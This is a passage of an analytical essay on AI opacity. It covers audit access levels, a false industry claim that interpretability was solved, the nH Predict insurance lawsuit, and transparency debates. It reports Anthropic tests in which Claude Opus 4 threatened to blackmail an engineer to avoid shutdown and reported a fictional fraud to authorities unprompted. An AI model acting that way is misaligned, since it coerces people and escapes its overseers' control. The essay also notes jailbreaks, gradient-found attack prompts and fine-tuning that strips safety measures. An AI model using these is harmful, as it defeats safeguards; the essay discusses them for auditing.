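Robin K. Hill's *Bigger than a Blackbox*, a column for the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, rejects the label for a different reason. The computer scientist Matt Welsh had written in the magazine that nobody understands how large AI models work, and Hill asks what such understanding would be. Hill sees no reason to expect a program that recognises dogs to have a unit for a wet nose or for fur, though people are puzzled when it has none. People may not know which features they use themselves, and might recognise a dog by its gait or the tilt of its head. Western societies once explained personality by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, and nobody would expect to find those in a network. Hill concludes that "we know exactly how deep learning works" and that it is a white box whose results don't fit our familiar concepts.

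Hill is right that a failed search for familiar features doesn't show that a network is beyond understanding. Researchers may need new concepts, as they might for a network that finds an unknown quantity in particle collisions. But until somebody develops them, people lack the description that Welsh said was missing.

Hill went further and called the search for meaningful units misguided. The Transluce repair is evidence against this as a general rule, because dates and Bible verses are familiar concepts and suppressing the activations linked to them changed the answer.

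### What the two sides still disagree about

Most of this disagreement is about words. Belrose means that people can see and alter everything in a network, while her critics mean that nobody can say why it gives one answer rather than another, and both claims are true of the same model. One critic later suggested dropping both labels and stating the claims instead. Everyone could then agree that developers will be able to see the weights and run gradient descent, and that a reasonable, intuitive explanation of a single answer might take decades of work.

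The remaining disagreement is over how much control access gives to people who don't understand the model. Belrose thinks it gives them a great deal. She doubts that anyone could ever hold a complete description of a language model in mind, and says that attempts to reverse-engineer models have a poor record in alignment compared with training on people's ratings of answers. That kind of training turned language models that were hard to control into usable assistants without anyone first having to describe their mechanisms.

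The results of such training can be shallow, however. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. Users have also recovered forbidden abilities with jailbreaks, prompts that get around those measures. Belrose regards jailbreaks as a separate problem, because even a well-meaning human assistant can be manipulated. But the fine-tuning studies suggest that the original training had suppressed the harmful behaviour without removing the ability. They also show that anyone who holds the weights, including people who want the harmful behaviour back, can control the model with little effort.

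Access to a model's weights gives developers considerable control over behaviour they can measure, but much less assurance about behaviour they haven't thought to test. Partial understanding might give them more of that assurance. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind interpretability team that gave up ambitious reverse-engineering, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that neural networks are "only kind of a black box". In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he describes judging research by its results on today's models, using tasks that stand in for safety problems.

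### What auditors learn from inside a model

Access matters a great deal to auditors, who check whether a system meets a standard and what risks it carries. In 2024, Casper and colleagues distinguished several levels of access. At the time, as far as the public knew, developers who invited outside audits of their leading proprietary models had mostly limited auditors to sending queries and reading the answers.

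| Access | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Choose inputs and analyse the outputs |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as certain activations or the probabilities of possible next words |
| De facto white-box | Run any procedure on the model indirectly, without being able to copy the weights |
| White-box | See and use everything in the model, including weights, activations and gradients, and fine-tune it |
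| Outside-the-box | Examine material about the model, such as code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results |

An auditor who can only query a model has to guess which inputs matter, because there are too many to try them all. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system will behave, as the tester of networks A and B found on a small scale. Queries are especially bad at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. They also don't show whether a harmless answer came from the model or from a filter placed in front of it. A developer who knows the test questions can change the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor also can't rely on asking a language model for its reasons, because its explanations tend not to match how it reached its answer.

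With the weights, the auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail. Some of these inputs look like gibberish, so a person would be very unlikely to think of them. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, used prompts that researchers had developed on open models. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to see whether it has dangerous abilities that it doesn't normally show. Neither method requires a description of the mechanism, so these examples support Belrose's view that access is valuable by itself.

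Another of their examples concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers when a user reveals that she is conservative or liberal. If he can only query the model, he has to collect answers and look for pandering. With internal access, he can train a simple program to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. Casper and colleagues say that if the program can't do this, that is stronger evidence that the model won't pander in this way. But the program may fail only because it is too weak, and even if it succeeds, the model may not use the information in its answers. To find out whether it does, the auditor would have to edit the activations and see whether the answers change.

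Even complete access to a model leaves out much of its history. Casper and colleagues note that researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked. Documents can also show an auditor things that can't be learned from the weights, such as why a developer made a design choice and what it did after its own tests found a problem.

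Developers worry that auditors might leak a model or its trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could run their procedures remotely without copying the weights, or work at the developer's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors could add legal protection. While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

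*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to queries. It argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system and carries fewer risks than deeper access. It also claims that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong if the developer can recognise the test questions, but auditors should still test the product people use, including its filters, as well as the bare model. The two papers are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

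### A claim that the problem had gone away

In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) began telling governments that the black-box problem had been solved. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), Casado, a partner at the firm, told a United States Senate forum that people who favour safety guidelines often point to the "blackbox" nature of AI models, but that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem". The firm made nearly the same claim to a House of Lords committee in its *written evidence on Large Language Models*, which *If Anyone Builds It* quotes as saying that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue".

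Both documents defend open-source AI, and Casado's shows how the two meanings were confused. He argued that heavy regulation is unnecessary when developers publish their code, because thousands of people then search it for flaws. This argument about access works for ordinary software because programmers write code in terms that other programmers can read. Publishing a model's weights gives outsiders the same access, but the weights aren't in readable terms. Casado addressed this difference by asserting that the industry had made models' reasoning explainable.

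Researchers rejected the assertion. Nanda said that almost anyone in machine learning should have known it was false, and that it was not a reasonable misinterpretation. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". Casado later acknowledged, when pressed, that the statement wasn't true. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the firm's version for the US president, said he hadn't proofread it and that it was "clearly incorrect". According to *If Anyone Builds It*, neither the firm nor the signatories are known to have tried to correct the record with either government.

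The firm could have defended open models without the false sentence. Transluce could trace the mistake about 9.11 because Llama's weights were public. The firm also made a sounder point in its evidence to the Lords, that academics can't afford to build large models and would be shut out of the research without open ones.

In *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May* (2024), Stephen Casper partly blamed Anthropic, whose publicity for its interpretability work might have encouraged the misconception. Readers replied that Anthropic's researchers had always said much remained to be done, and that Andreessen Horowitz was at fault. Casper agreed that this was basically fair but still thought confident headlines had contributed. The dates support his readers, because when Casado addressed the Senate forum in December 2023, the Anthropic result then in the news was two months old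 and concerned a small, single-layer language model.

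## The view that opacity is chosen by those who build and deploy systems

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, focuses on the people who put a system to use, whereas the arguments so far have focused on how much of the trained model people can read or control. Kroll argues that somebody always decided the system was good enough for a job, and that outsiders can demand the reasons for that decision whether or not anyone can follow the calculations. If they can't get the reasons, someone with power over the system has withheld them or never worked them out.

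### Kroll's argument

Kroll thinks that engineers who say they "cannot" understand an algorithm are looking at it too mechanically. People build a computer system for a purpose, and before using it they have to conclude, at least informally, that it suits that purpose. He therefore considers it a category error to call the system inscrutable, because doing so attributes to a machine values that belong to the people who designed, built and fielded it. On this view, an applicant who wants to know why software refused her a loan should ask the lender why it considered the software suitable for making loan decisions.

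He describes two ways to understand a system and borrows their names from logic. An intensional definition of a collection gives a rule for membership, such as "positive even numbers below ten", while an extensional definition lists the members, in this case 2, 4, 6 and 8. Intensional understanding of a system means knowing what its designers wanted it to do and why they built it the way they did. A reviewer can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected, and whether a harmful result came from this design or would have come from any of the alternatives too. In fields such as aviation, developers already write assurance cases, which are documents meant to convince a sceptical expert that a system works as intended.

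Extensional understanding comes from studying a system's inputs, outputs and effects on people, so it is useful when the owner won't release design documents. Kroll gives the example of COMPAS, a risk score that informs bail decisions in the United States. The news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS and found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

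Kroll concedes that some developers apply a learning algorithm to data without deciding what the results should capture, and that the resulting system's mechanism is hard to understand. But he calls this barrier "illusory" because the developers chose to work that way, perhaps out of laziness, and could learn enough about the system through experiments or new data. If they deploy an inadequate system anyway, he wants people to call it malpractice. Doctors can't foresee every outcome either, but we still punish those who fall below a standard of care. Malpractice would cover only bad outcomes that more responsible behaviour would have avoided, not every mistake. Kroll admitted in 2018 that what counts as responsible enough was "almost entirely unexplored", so his accusation lacks a standard to judge it by.

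Burrell lists the complexity of machine learning as a source of opacity separate from secrecy. Kroll replies that complexity is a choice too, since aircraft systems are complex and still have strong safety guarantees. The comparison doesn't suit neural networks very well, because aircraft engineers specify what each part must do before building it, whereas nobody specifies what the middle layers of a trained network should compute.

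### Whether a justified system is an understood one

People can examine a decision to use a system while the system remains opaque. Suppose a developer had approved network A, the small network that adds its two inputs, after testing only the four on/off combinations. A reviewer who asked for the developer's reasons would learn, without reading any weights, that nobody had tried the inputs halfway between on and off. That would be useful to know, but she still wouldn't know what the network does with those inputs until she ran it or did the algebra.

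A similar difficulty arises in one of Kroll's own examples, in which a lender's model learns that well-dressed borrowers tend to have higher incomes. Kroll says that a critical evaluation should reject such a model, because nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy and applicants could exploit the rule. A reviewer can easily spot the problem if "quality of clothing" is a named input. But if the model works from video interviews, the reviewer has to suspect that clothing matters and test for it, or find the dependence inside the network, because validation mostly catches faults that somebody thought to look for.

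If opacity is a person's lack of the knowledge relevant to their purpose, Kroll's argument holds only for some people. A regulator who wants to know whether a lender took reasonable care can find out from the lender's records and tests, but an engineer who has to repair a particular fault may need to understand the mechanism. Kroll overreaches when he writes in his summary that mechanisms "can always be examined and explained", because nobody can yet do this for a large neural network in terms people can use. In the body of the paper, he grants that audits aren't guaranteed to uncover a mechanism and that effective white-box testing of machine learning is "far from settled". His more careful claim, that no system is *wholly* inscrutable, is much weaker, but it is enough to deny developers the excuse that they have nothing to explain.

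### Models with no single purpose

A credit score has a single purpose, so a reviewer knows what "fit for purpose" means for it. Customers use a general-purpose language model for essays, code and medical questions, and the developer can't have judged it fit for a use that nobody had thought of when it was released.

Kroll's argument can still hold in part if it is applied to the deployer. A hospital that uses a language model to summarise patients' notes has a definite purpose, and it can compare the summaries with the notes before relying on them. Anyone can then ask to see the comparison. But the hospital doesn't know which tests the model failed during development, and the developer doesn't know the hospital's patients, so each can truthfully say the other holds part of the evidence. When someone at home asks a chatbot about a rash, there is no deployer like the hospital between that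 person and the developer.

The closest thing the developer has to a specification is a list of things the model must never do. Kroll writes that engineers of safety-critical systems start from invariants, properties that must always hold. For example, moving a pilot's control must always move the matching surface on the aircraft, so the engineers install several actuators in case one fails. An AI developer can likewise declare that its model must never help anyone make a biological weapon, but the developer has no component it can install to guarantee this, and no finite number of test questions can prove it. Even so, the developer chose to release the model, and it can explain which dangerous uses it tested and what failure rate it accepted. Kroll's argument therefore still applies to the decision to release a general-purpose model, but a good explanation of that decision doesn't show that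 the model is fit for every job people give it.

### Why an organisation might prefer secrecy

Kroll attributes opacity to power but says little about what the powerful gain from it. The legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg addressed this in 2026 by treating opacity as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, but has interests of its own. For instance, a homeowner who can't watch an estate agent negotiate may not know whether the agent accepted a low offer to get a quick commission.

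Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal and the organisations that design or use decision-making systems as its agents. An organisation can design a system to serve itself and keep the design secret so that nobody notices. They say only that private organisations are the public's agents to varying degrees. One could object that a private lender works for its shareholders and that the public never hired it, but their concern doesn't depend much on calling the lender an agent, because it applies wherever an organisation benefits from errors that harm other people.

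Organisations often defend secrecy by saying that people who know how a system works will game it. Cofone and Strandburg count behaviour as gaming only if it gets someone a result they don't deserve. By that definition, a borrower who learns that late payments lower her score and starts paying on time isn't gaming the system. Gaming wastes people's effort and makes the system's decisions less informative, but Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure makes it likely only in limited circumstances. This is plausible for many systems, because people can't change some of the factors that affect their scores, such as age.

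The other common defence is that the method is a trade secret. Cofone and Strandburg accept that forced disclosure could discourage innovation, but add that secrecy also stops competitors from improving on an idea. They think courts and regulators should scrutinise both defences, because the party making them may have something to hide. They also say an organisation could release information in stages or show some of it only to certain audiences. It could usually disclose the characteristics of its training data and its main design parameters without enabling gaming or harming innovation, even if nobody can explain the model's mechanism.

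They look at an organisation's mistakes to decide when it should disclose more. Strong disparities between social groups, or errors that fall mostly on one side, would create a presumption in favour of disclosure, which the organisation could try to rebut. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 300 of every 1,000 valid claims but wrongly pays only 10 of every 1,000 invalid ones. The first kind of mistake saves it money and the second costs it money, so one would expect this pattern from a self-serving design. But an overcautious fraud check designed in good faith might also produce it, which is a good reason to let the insurer respond.

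Disparities between groups can also have an innocent cause. Kroll points out that the gap in COMPAS scores follows mathematically from the groups' different arrest rates once the designers require a score to mean the same risk for everyone. An invented example with 100 people in each group shows how this happens.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high-risk | 50, of whom 30 are arrested again | 20, of whom 12 are arrested again |
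| Rated low-risk | 50, of whom 10 are arrested again | 80, of whom 16 are arrested again |
| Not arrested again | 60 | 72 |
| Wrongly rated high-risk, as a share of those not arrested again | 20 of 60, or 33% | 8 of 72, or 11% |

In both groups, a high rating means a 60% chance of another arrest, and a low rating means a 20% chance. Yet among people who are not arrested again, those in group 1 are three times as likely to receive a high rating as those in group 2. This gap means that somebody chose one kind of fairness over another and should explain why, though it doesn't prove that anyone hid anything.

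The presumption has a practical weakness, because outsiders need a record of outcomes to see the pattern, and the organisation usually holds that record. It would first have to disclose some error rates. The litigation over an American insurance tool shows how hard those rates can be to obtain.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide health coverage that the US government funds for older people. In July 2019 the company naviHealth began managing post-hospital care for UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage members. UnitedHealth Group, UnitedHealthcare's parent company, bought naviHealth in 2020. In November 2023 patients and the estates of patients sued, alleging that the companies had let a naviHealth tool called nH Predict determine when they stopped paying for care.

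The tool estimates how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), it compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls it a care support tool. The tool also estimates how much function patients will regain, the help they will need after discharge and their risk of returning to hospital.

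The company says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 physicians, who alone can deny coverage and who, according to the company, don't rely on nH Predict to do so. But the company acknowledges that coordinators use the tool to help decide when to review a patient's stay, so the tool can influence when the question of ending coverage comes up.

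STAT, a health news outlet, reported that naviHealth pressured staff to follow the estimates. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) recounts that the company told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the projected number of days, and later within 1%. A news report in the AI Incident Database dates the two targets to 2022 and 2023 and attributes them to documents that STAT obtained. STAT also found that the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm when employees argued for more time.

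For a projected stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to every patient, it would leave almost no room for clinical judgement. STAT's entry for the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* calls it an "overall target". If that means an average, a coordinator could let one patient stay longer only by sending another home sooner. The entry adds that employees who didn't stay close to the predictions risked losing their jobs. UnitedHealth told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denied the plaintiffs' allegations about the target and about disciplining staff.

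The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022, aged 91. Wendell Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, writes that UnitedHealthcare covered Lokken's rehabilitation for about 19 days and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, says that an algorithm determined when the coverage ended. UnitedHealth admits that Lokken was injured and that it didn't cover the services he received after the denial, but denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

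### What the denial and appeal figures mean

The plaintiffs say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. They base this on an allegation that patients who appeal win more than 90% of the time, which they make "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they lack direct knowledge. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but they cite a study of marketplace plans that people buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act, not of Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealth denies the allegations and notes that the figure for successful appeals appears to cover the whole market rather than its own plans.

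Even if both figures were right, they would barely narrow down the error rate. Out of 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200 and win 180. The other 99,800 might all be correct or all be wrong, so the share of wrongful denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. Patients with strong cases are also probably more likely to appeal.

Potter gives better figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole. In 2023 insurers denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorization, meaning approval before treatment. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. If a successful appeal shows that the denial was wrong, at least 307,000 of the denials were wrong, or nearly one in ten. These figures cover every insurer and every kind of care, so they can't show how nH Predict performed. Appeals also reveal only wrongful denials, because no patient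 appeals when an insurer pays for too long.

A denial can be wrongful even when the prediction behind it is accurate. If the tool perfectly predicted the median stay of similar patients, half of them would still need longer. An insurer that treated the estimate as a limit would cut off many patients too early, and the people who decided to use the estimate that way would be responsible.

In October 2024, the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, which drew on documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. Axios (2024) reported the committee's finding that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for prior authorization rose every year while the company was automating the process. A federal magistrate judge later cited the report as confirming that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute (after a hospital stay) claims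 more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict.

The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how much the tool contributed. naviHealth's staff and software arrived at UnitedHealthcare in the same month, so comparing the years before and after can't separate their effects. Post-acute care also includes rehabilitation hospitals, where the company says it doesn't use nH Predict. Pressure on the company has continued. In a letter to UnitedHealthcare dated 14 July 2026, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, two members of the subcommittee, contrasted insurers' claims that they were making prior authorization less burdensome with new reports from the health department's inspector general.

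### What the court made the company hand over

Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in the lawsuit in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care, so the remaining question is whether the company kept that promise.

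The two sides then fought over documents. On 9 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins gave the plaintiffs part of what they wanted (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026).

| UnitedHealth had to produce | UnitedHealth did not have to produce |
|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals and whether the designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind the tool |
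| The names of the people who developed it | Disciplinary records for all naviHealth employees |
| Evaluation, pay and discipline records for staff who recommend post-acute care, including physicians | Documents on compliance with accepted standards of medical practice |
| Documents on the purchase of naviHealth to handle post-acute claims and on projected savings | The overall value, revenue and profits of its businesses |
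| Its internal AI Review Board's records on the tool | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |

Most of the information the plaintiffs won is what Kroll would have told them to ask for: the system's purpose, who approved it, and how the company supervised its use. Elkins wasn't persuaded that the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines were relevant to the contract claims. Those materials probably wouldn't show whether a physician or a tool had made a particular decision. If the plaintiffs had to prove that the estimates were inaccurate, they would have a much stronger case for seeing the data and rules. Elkins didn't decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and left that for later in the case.

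Since then the dispute has become partly about money. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), filed in August, argues that members overpaid for their insurance because they didn't know the company would substitute nH Predict for the review it had promised. UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, a rule that can stop customers from challenging prices a company has filed with a regulator. On 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed this and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. When the company filed its answer on 4 September, the court hadn't certified the case as a class action, and nobody had established whether the tool denied anyone care.

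A company can supply the most important missing facts from its files, without any research into how models work. The public doesn't know how often coverage ended on the day the tool projected, what the reviewing physicians saw, or how many denials they issued against a coordinator's advice. UnitedHealth denies the plaintiffs' allegation that employees refused to give patients their nH Predict reports because the information was proprietary. When the company objected to handing over the data, rules and source code, it argued that they were irrelevant, not that nobody could understand them.

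There may also be technical questions, such as why the tool projected 17 days for one patient and 25 for another. That could be easy or hard to answer, depending on the kind of model naviHealth chose. But even a full answer wouldn't show whether a physician had exercised independent judgement, which is what the lawsuit is about.

### How much AI developers disclose

In October 2023 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores the developers of large general-purpose models on what they disclose. Each of its 100 yes-or-no indicators is worth one point. The indicators cover what went into the model (such as data, labour and computing power), its abilities and risks, and its distribution and use after release.

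| Edition | Developers | Average score out of 100 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 12 to 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 33 to 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | about 40 | 14 to 95 |

For the first edition, the researchers searched for information that developers had already published. For the second, they asked developers to submit reports, and each developer disclosed new information on about 17 indicators on average. This supports Kroll, since the developers already had the information but disclosed it only when asked. In the 2025 edition, IBM had the highest score, 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The nature of neural networks is unlikely to explain such a wide range, because all these companies train them.

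The fall in the average between 2024 and 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers revised the indicators and assessed a different group of companies. Developers disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models and with what effects. They choose the data and pay for the computing. They know less about the effects on users, though they could collect more evidence and publish it.

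### What complete disclosure would leave out

The most serious objection to the view that opacity is a choice is that developers can't disclose an explanation they don't have. A developer could score 100 on the index without understanding its model. If it also published its training code, all its training data and the minutes of every meeting about the release, readers would learn who chose the data and whether managers ignored warnings. They still wouldn't learn how the network turns a question into an answer.

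Kroll replies that people often don't need to know the mechanism, since we hold other people to account without knowing how their brains reach decisions. This is convincing for nH Predict, where the plaintiffs need to know what the staff did, but less so when the mechanism bears on whether a model is fit for use. A developer might want to know whether an AI agent that behaved well in every test will still behave well when it has access to a company's servers and nobody is watching. Even if the developer disclosed all its reasons for thinking so, those reasons might not be good enough.

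In that case the developer chose to release the agent without understanding its mechanism, even though it didn't choose that ignorance. Whether releasing it was malpractice depends on how much a developer ought to know before giving a system a particular job. A developer needs less assurance about an agent that sorts holiday photographs than about one that runs a hospital's computers, and Kroll doesn't say in the paper where to draw the line between them.

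## The view that talk of black boxes shields companies from blame

Some critics accept that nobody can fully explain a large neural network, but object that saying so helps companies avoid blame. They think people who hear that a model is a mystery will ask why it did something and forget to ask who trained, tested and sold it. Maya Indira Ganesh, a cultural scientist quoted in HOLO, says that calling AI a black box leads us to demand transparency of algorithms "rather than of the institutions that create and maintain them".

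This view is about the effect of calling models black boxes, so the relevant evidence is what companies withhold, what they ask of governments, and whom people blame after something goes wrong. Research on how models work internally can't settle whether the view is right.

### Salvaggio on what companies could disclose

In *The Black Box Myth* (2025), the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio separates interpretability from transparency. Interpretability is still a research problem, but a company can be transparent by publishing what it already has: the training data, the criteria for judging that data, any rules for altering users' prompts or the model's replies, and the system prompt (the instructions the company gives the model before the user's words). Salvaggio calls these design decisions and says that none of them is a black box.

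His clearest example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. Musk had promised a "maximum truth-seeking AI". According to Salvaggio, Grok turned out to be a standard language model whose distinctive character came from an instruction in its hidden system prompt to give "truthful and based insights" and challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. That instruction probably doesn't explain everything about Grok, because the company also chose its training data. But anyone can understand the instruction without knowing mathematics, and a user who hasn't seen it might think Grok's opinions arose somewhere deep in the network.

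Salvaggio adds that earlier campaigners against black boxes wanted to know what data and procedures banks were using to automate loan decisions, not how the mathematics inside neural networks worked. In his view, the industry now uses "black box" to mean a scientific puzzle, which makes the older demand easier to overlook.

Salvaggio also thinks the phrase encourages people to imagine a mind inside the model. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company. Emails it was given showed that an engineer planned to shut it down and implied that he was having an affair. In 84% of the runs, the model threatened to blackmail him. In another test, researchers told Claude to "act boldly" in service of its values, and it reported a fictional fraud at a drug company to the government and the press. In both cases, he says, the model produced text to suit a scene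 the testers had written and made no moral choice.

The prompts explain a good deal, and news reports that leave them out are misleading. But Salvaggio goes too far when he says the model "inevitably" produced blackmail, since 16% of the runs did not produce it. A developer can't tell from the prompt why the rate was 84% rather than 40%, or what it would be in a real office. And if the model can send the email, it matters little to the engineer whether it chose to threaten him or imitated a character who would.

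### Whether models only repeat what is frequent

Salvaggio concedes that Amodei was right when he wrote that developers don't understand how their models work. He tries to limit the concession by saying that "what appears most often in the dataset happens most often in the model's text". If this were true, outsiders could learn most of what they need to know from a list of the training data.

Some of a model's habits do come from how often things appear in its training text. A model trained on text in which nurses are nearly always women will tend to write about female nurses. But frequency doesn't explain a model's output in general, because a language model estimates which word is likely *given the words before it*, and most long prompts have never appeared anywhere. Counting phrases would not have produced the poem about bees in trochaic hexameter that Gyges asked for. Transluce also fixed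 the 9.11 mistake without changing the model's training data.

Developers also train models deliberately to depart from what is frequent. After the first stage of training, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their preferences to give each possible answer a score, r. Further training then raises the probability of high-scoring answers. In the standard mathematical treatment, the best result for two answers A and B is

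new odds of B against A = old odds × exp((r_B − r_A) / β)

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier habits. Suppose the model at first gives a rude answer, A, 90% of the time and a polite one, B, 10% of the time. The odds of B are then 1 to 9. If B scores 4 points higher and β is 1, the odds are multiplied by about 55, and the model now gives the polite answer about 86% of the time. The answer that was rare in the data has become the usual one.

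Correcting Salvaggio on this point helps his case for transparency. Singhal (2026) points out in *The Conscience Fallacy* that this training fits a model to the preferences of a particular group of people. The developer knows who those people were and what instructions they worked from, and could publish both without understanding the model's weights.

### Nelson on manufactured ignorance

Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who led the White House science office under President Biden, makes a broader accusation, using the word "agnotology", which the historian Robert Proctor uses for the strategic production of ignorance. The standard example is the tobacco industry, which told the public that the link between smoking and cancer was unproven even after its own scientists had accepted it. Nelson has lectured on "algorithmic agnotology" since 2025. Society + Technology at UW's *Tech Policy Lab's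 Distinguished Lecture emphasizes policies can offset AI's agnotology* (2025) reports that she compared AI companies with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries.

Alondra Nelson's abstract for Harvard's *The 2026 History of Science Frederick A. Jakobiec Public Lecture* (2026) says that AI companies blur the line between what people could find out with more research (epistemic uncertainty) and what is inherently unknowable (stochastic uncertainty). In doing so, she argues, they present "strategic opacity as technical inevitability". An earlier abstract, in the Tech Policy Lab's *Distinguished Lecture with Alondra Nelson* (2025), says that companies also disclose selectively and describe their systems' limitations as mysterious rather than systemic.

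Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous dose of a medicine in 3 of every 100 replies to the same question. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a user can't know which replies will be wrong, but anyone who asks the question often enough can estimate the rate. If the developer has done this and kept the result internal, it knows the rate and outsiders don't. A spokesman who responds to a question about the rate by saying "these systems are unpredictable" is describing only single replies.

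Nelson's distinction is useful, but it doesn't count against everyone who says that models are opaque. A network's mechanism belongs on the epistemic side, because research might uncover it. Amodei says this and asks for more of the research, so he isn't presenting the ignorance as inevitable. The tobacco comparison would fit best if companies secretly understood the mechanisms they call mysterious, but academics who have every weight of an open model can't explain how it works either. Companies didn't invent that ignorance, though they do withhold other information, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index found.

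Nelson's essay in *Field Theory* (2026) is more careful than the comparison with tobacco suggests. It attributes opacity to "commercial decisions to deploy systems that are not fully understood", along with trade secrecy, competition between companies and weak regulation. She calls the result "a political and economic strategy". On this account, a company can be responsible for selling a system even if it really doesn't understand it. The claim that companies keep the public ignorant on purpose is harder to establish. Her lecture draws on companies' statements, media and scholarly literature, which can reveal a pattern in how companies talk but are weaker evidence of their reasons.

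She also described the effect on the public in an Oxford podcast, *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2026), saying that many people stay out of debates about AI because others have told them, or made them believe, that it is too complex for them. She contrasted this with the Human Genome Project, whose scientists thought it was their job to explain. The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, whose development she led at the White House, sets out protections that people can judge without understanding a network. For example, people should know when AI is involved in a decision about a mortgage or a job, and have some recourse if they disagree with the outcome.

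The same idea applies to organisations that use AI but don't build it. Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, extends it to police forces, where an officer may rely on a system that has no agency and so can't answer for an investigation.

### Mystery combined with claims of accuracy

Salvaggio remarks that, without awe, "a lack of control over a technology makes it a shoddy system". In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) trace this awe to people describing deep learning as "superhuman" in its accuracy while also saying that nobody can fully explain how it gets its results. Either claim alone would invite ordinary questions about testing, but together they make the system sound like an oracle that is right for reasons beyond human understanding. Campolo and Crawford argue that this way of talking, which they call enchanted determinism,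 shields a system's creators from accountability while the system goes on classifying people.

One case cited in support of this view is a 2018 study in which researchers trained a classifier to infer sexual orientation from photographs on a dating site. Given one picture of a gay man and one of a straight man, it picked out the gay man 81% of the time, compared with 61% for human judges. Critics suggested that the classifier may have relied on cues such as glasses, make-up, facial hair and camera angle, rather than on something in the face that people can't see. These explanations can be tested, but someone who thinks the machine has a mysterious power is less likely to test them.

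In *Smoke & Mirrors*, Thomasen and Kellen (2025) apply the critique to law and say that people use claims of magic strategically, to avoid legal or moral responsibility. That is a stronger claim because it is about intent, and a researcher who is sincerely amazed by a result may talk the same way as a salesman. Either way, the effect on someone the system has misjudged may be much the same.

### Explanations that take the place of disclosure

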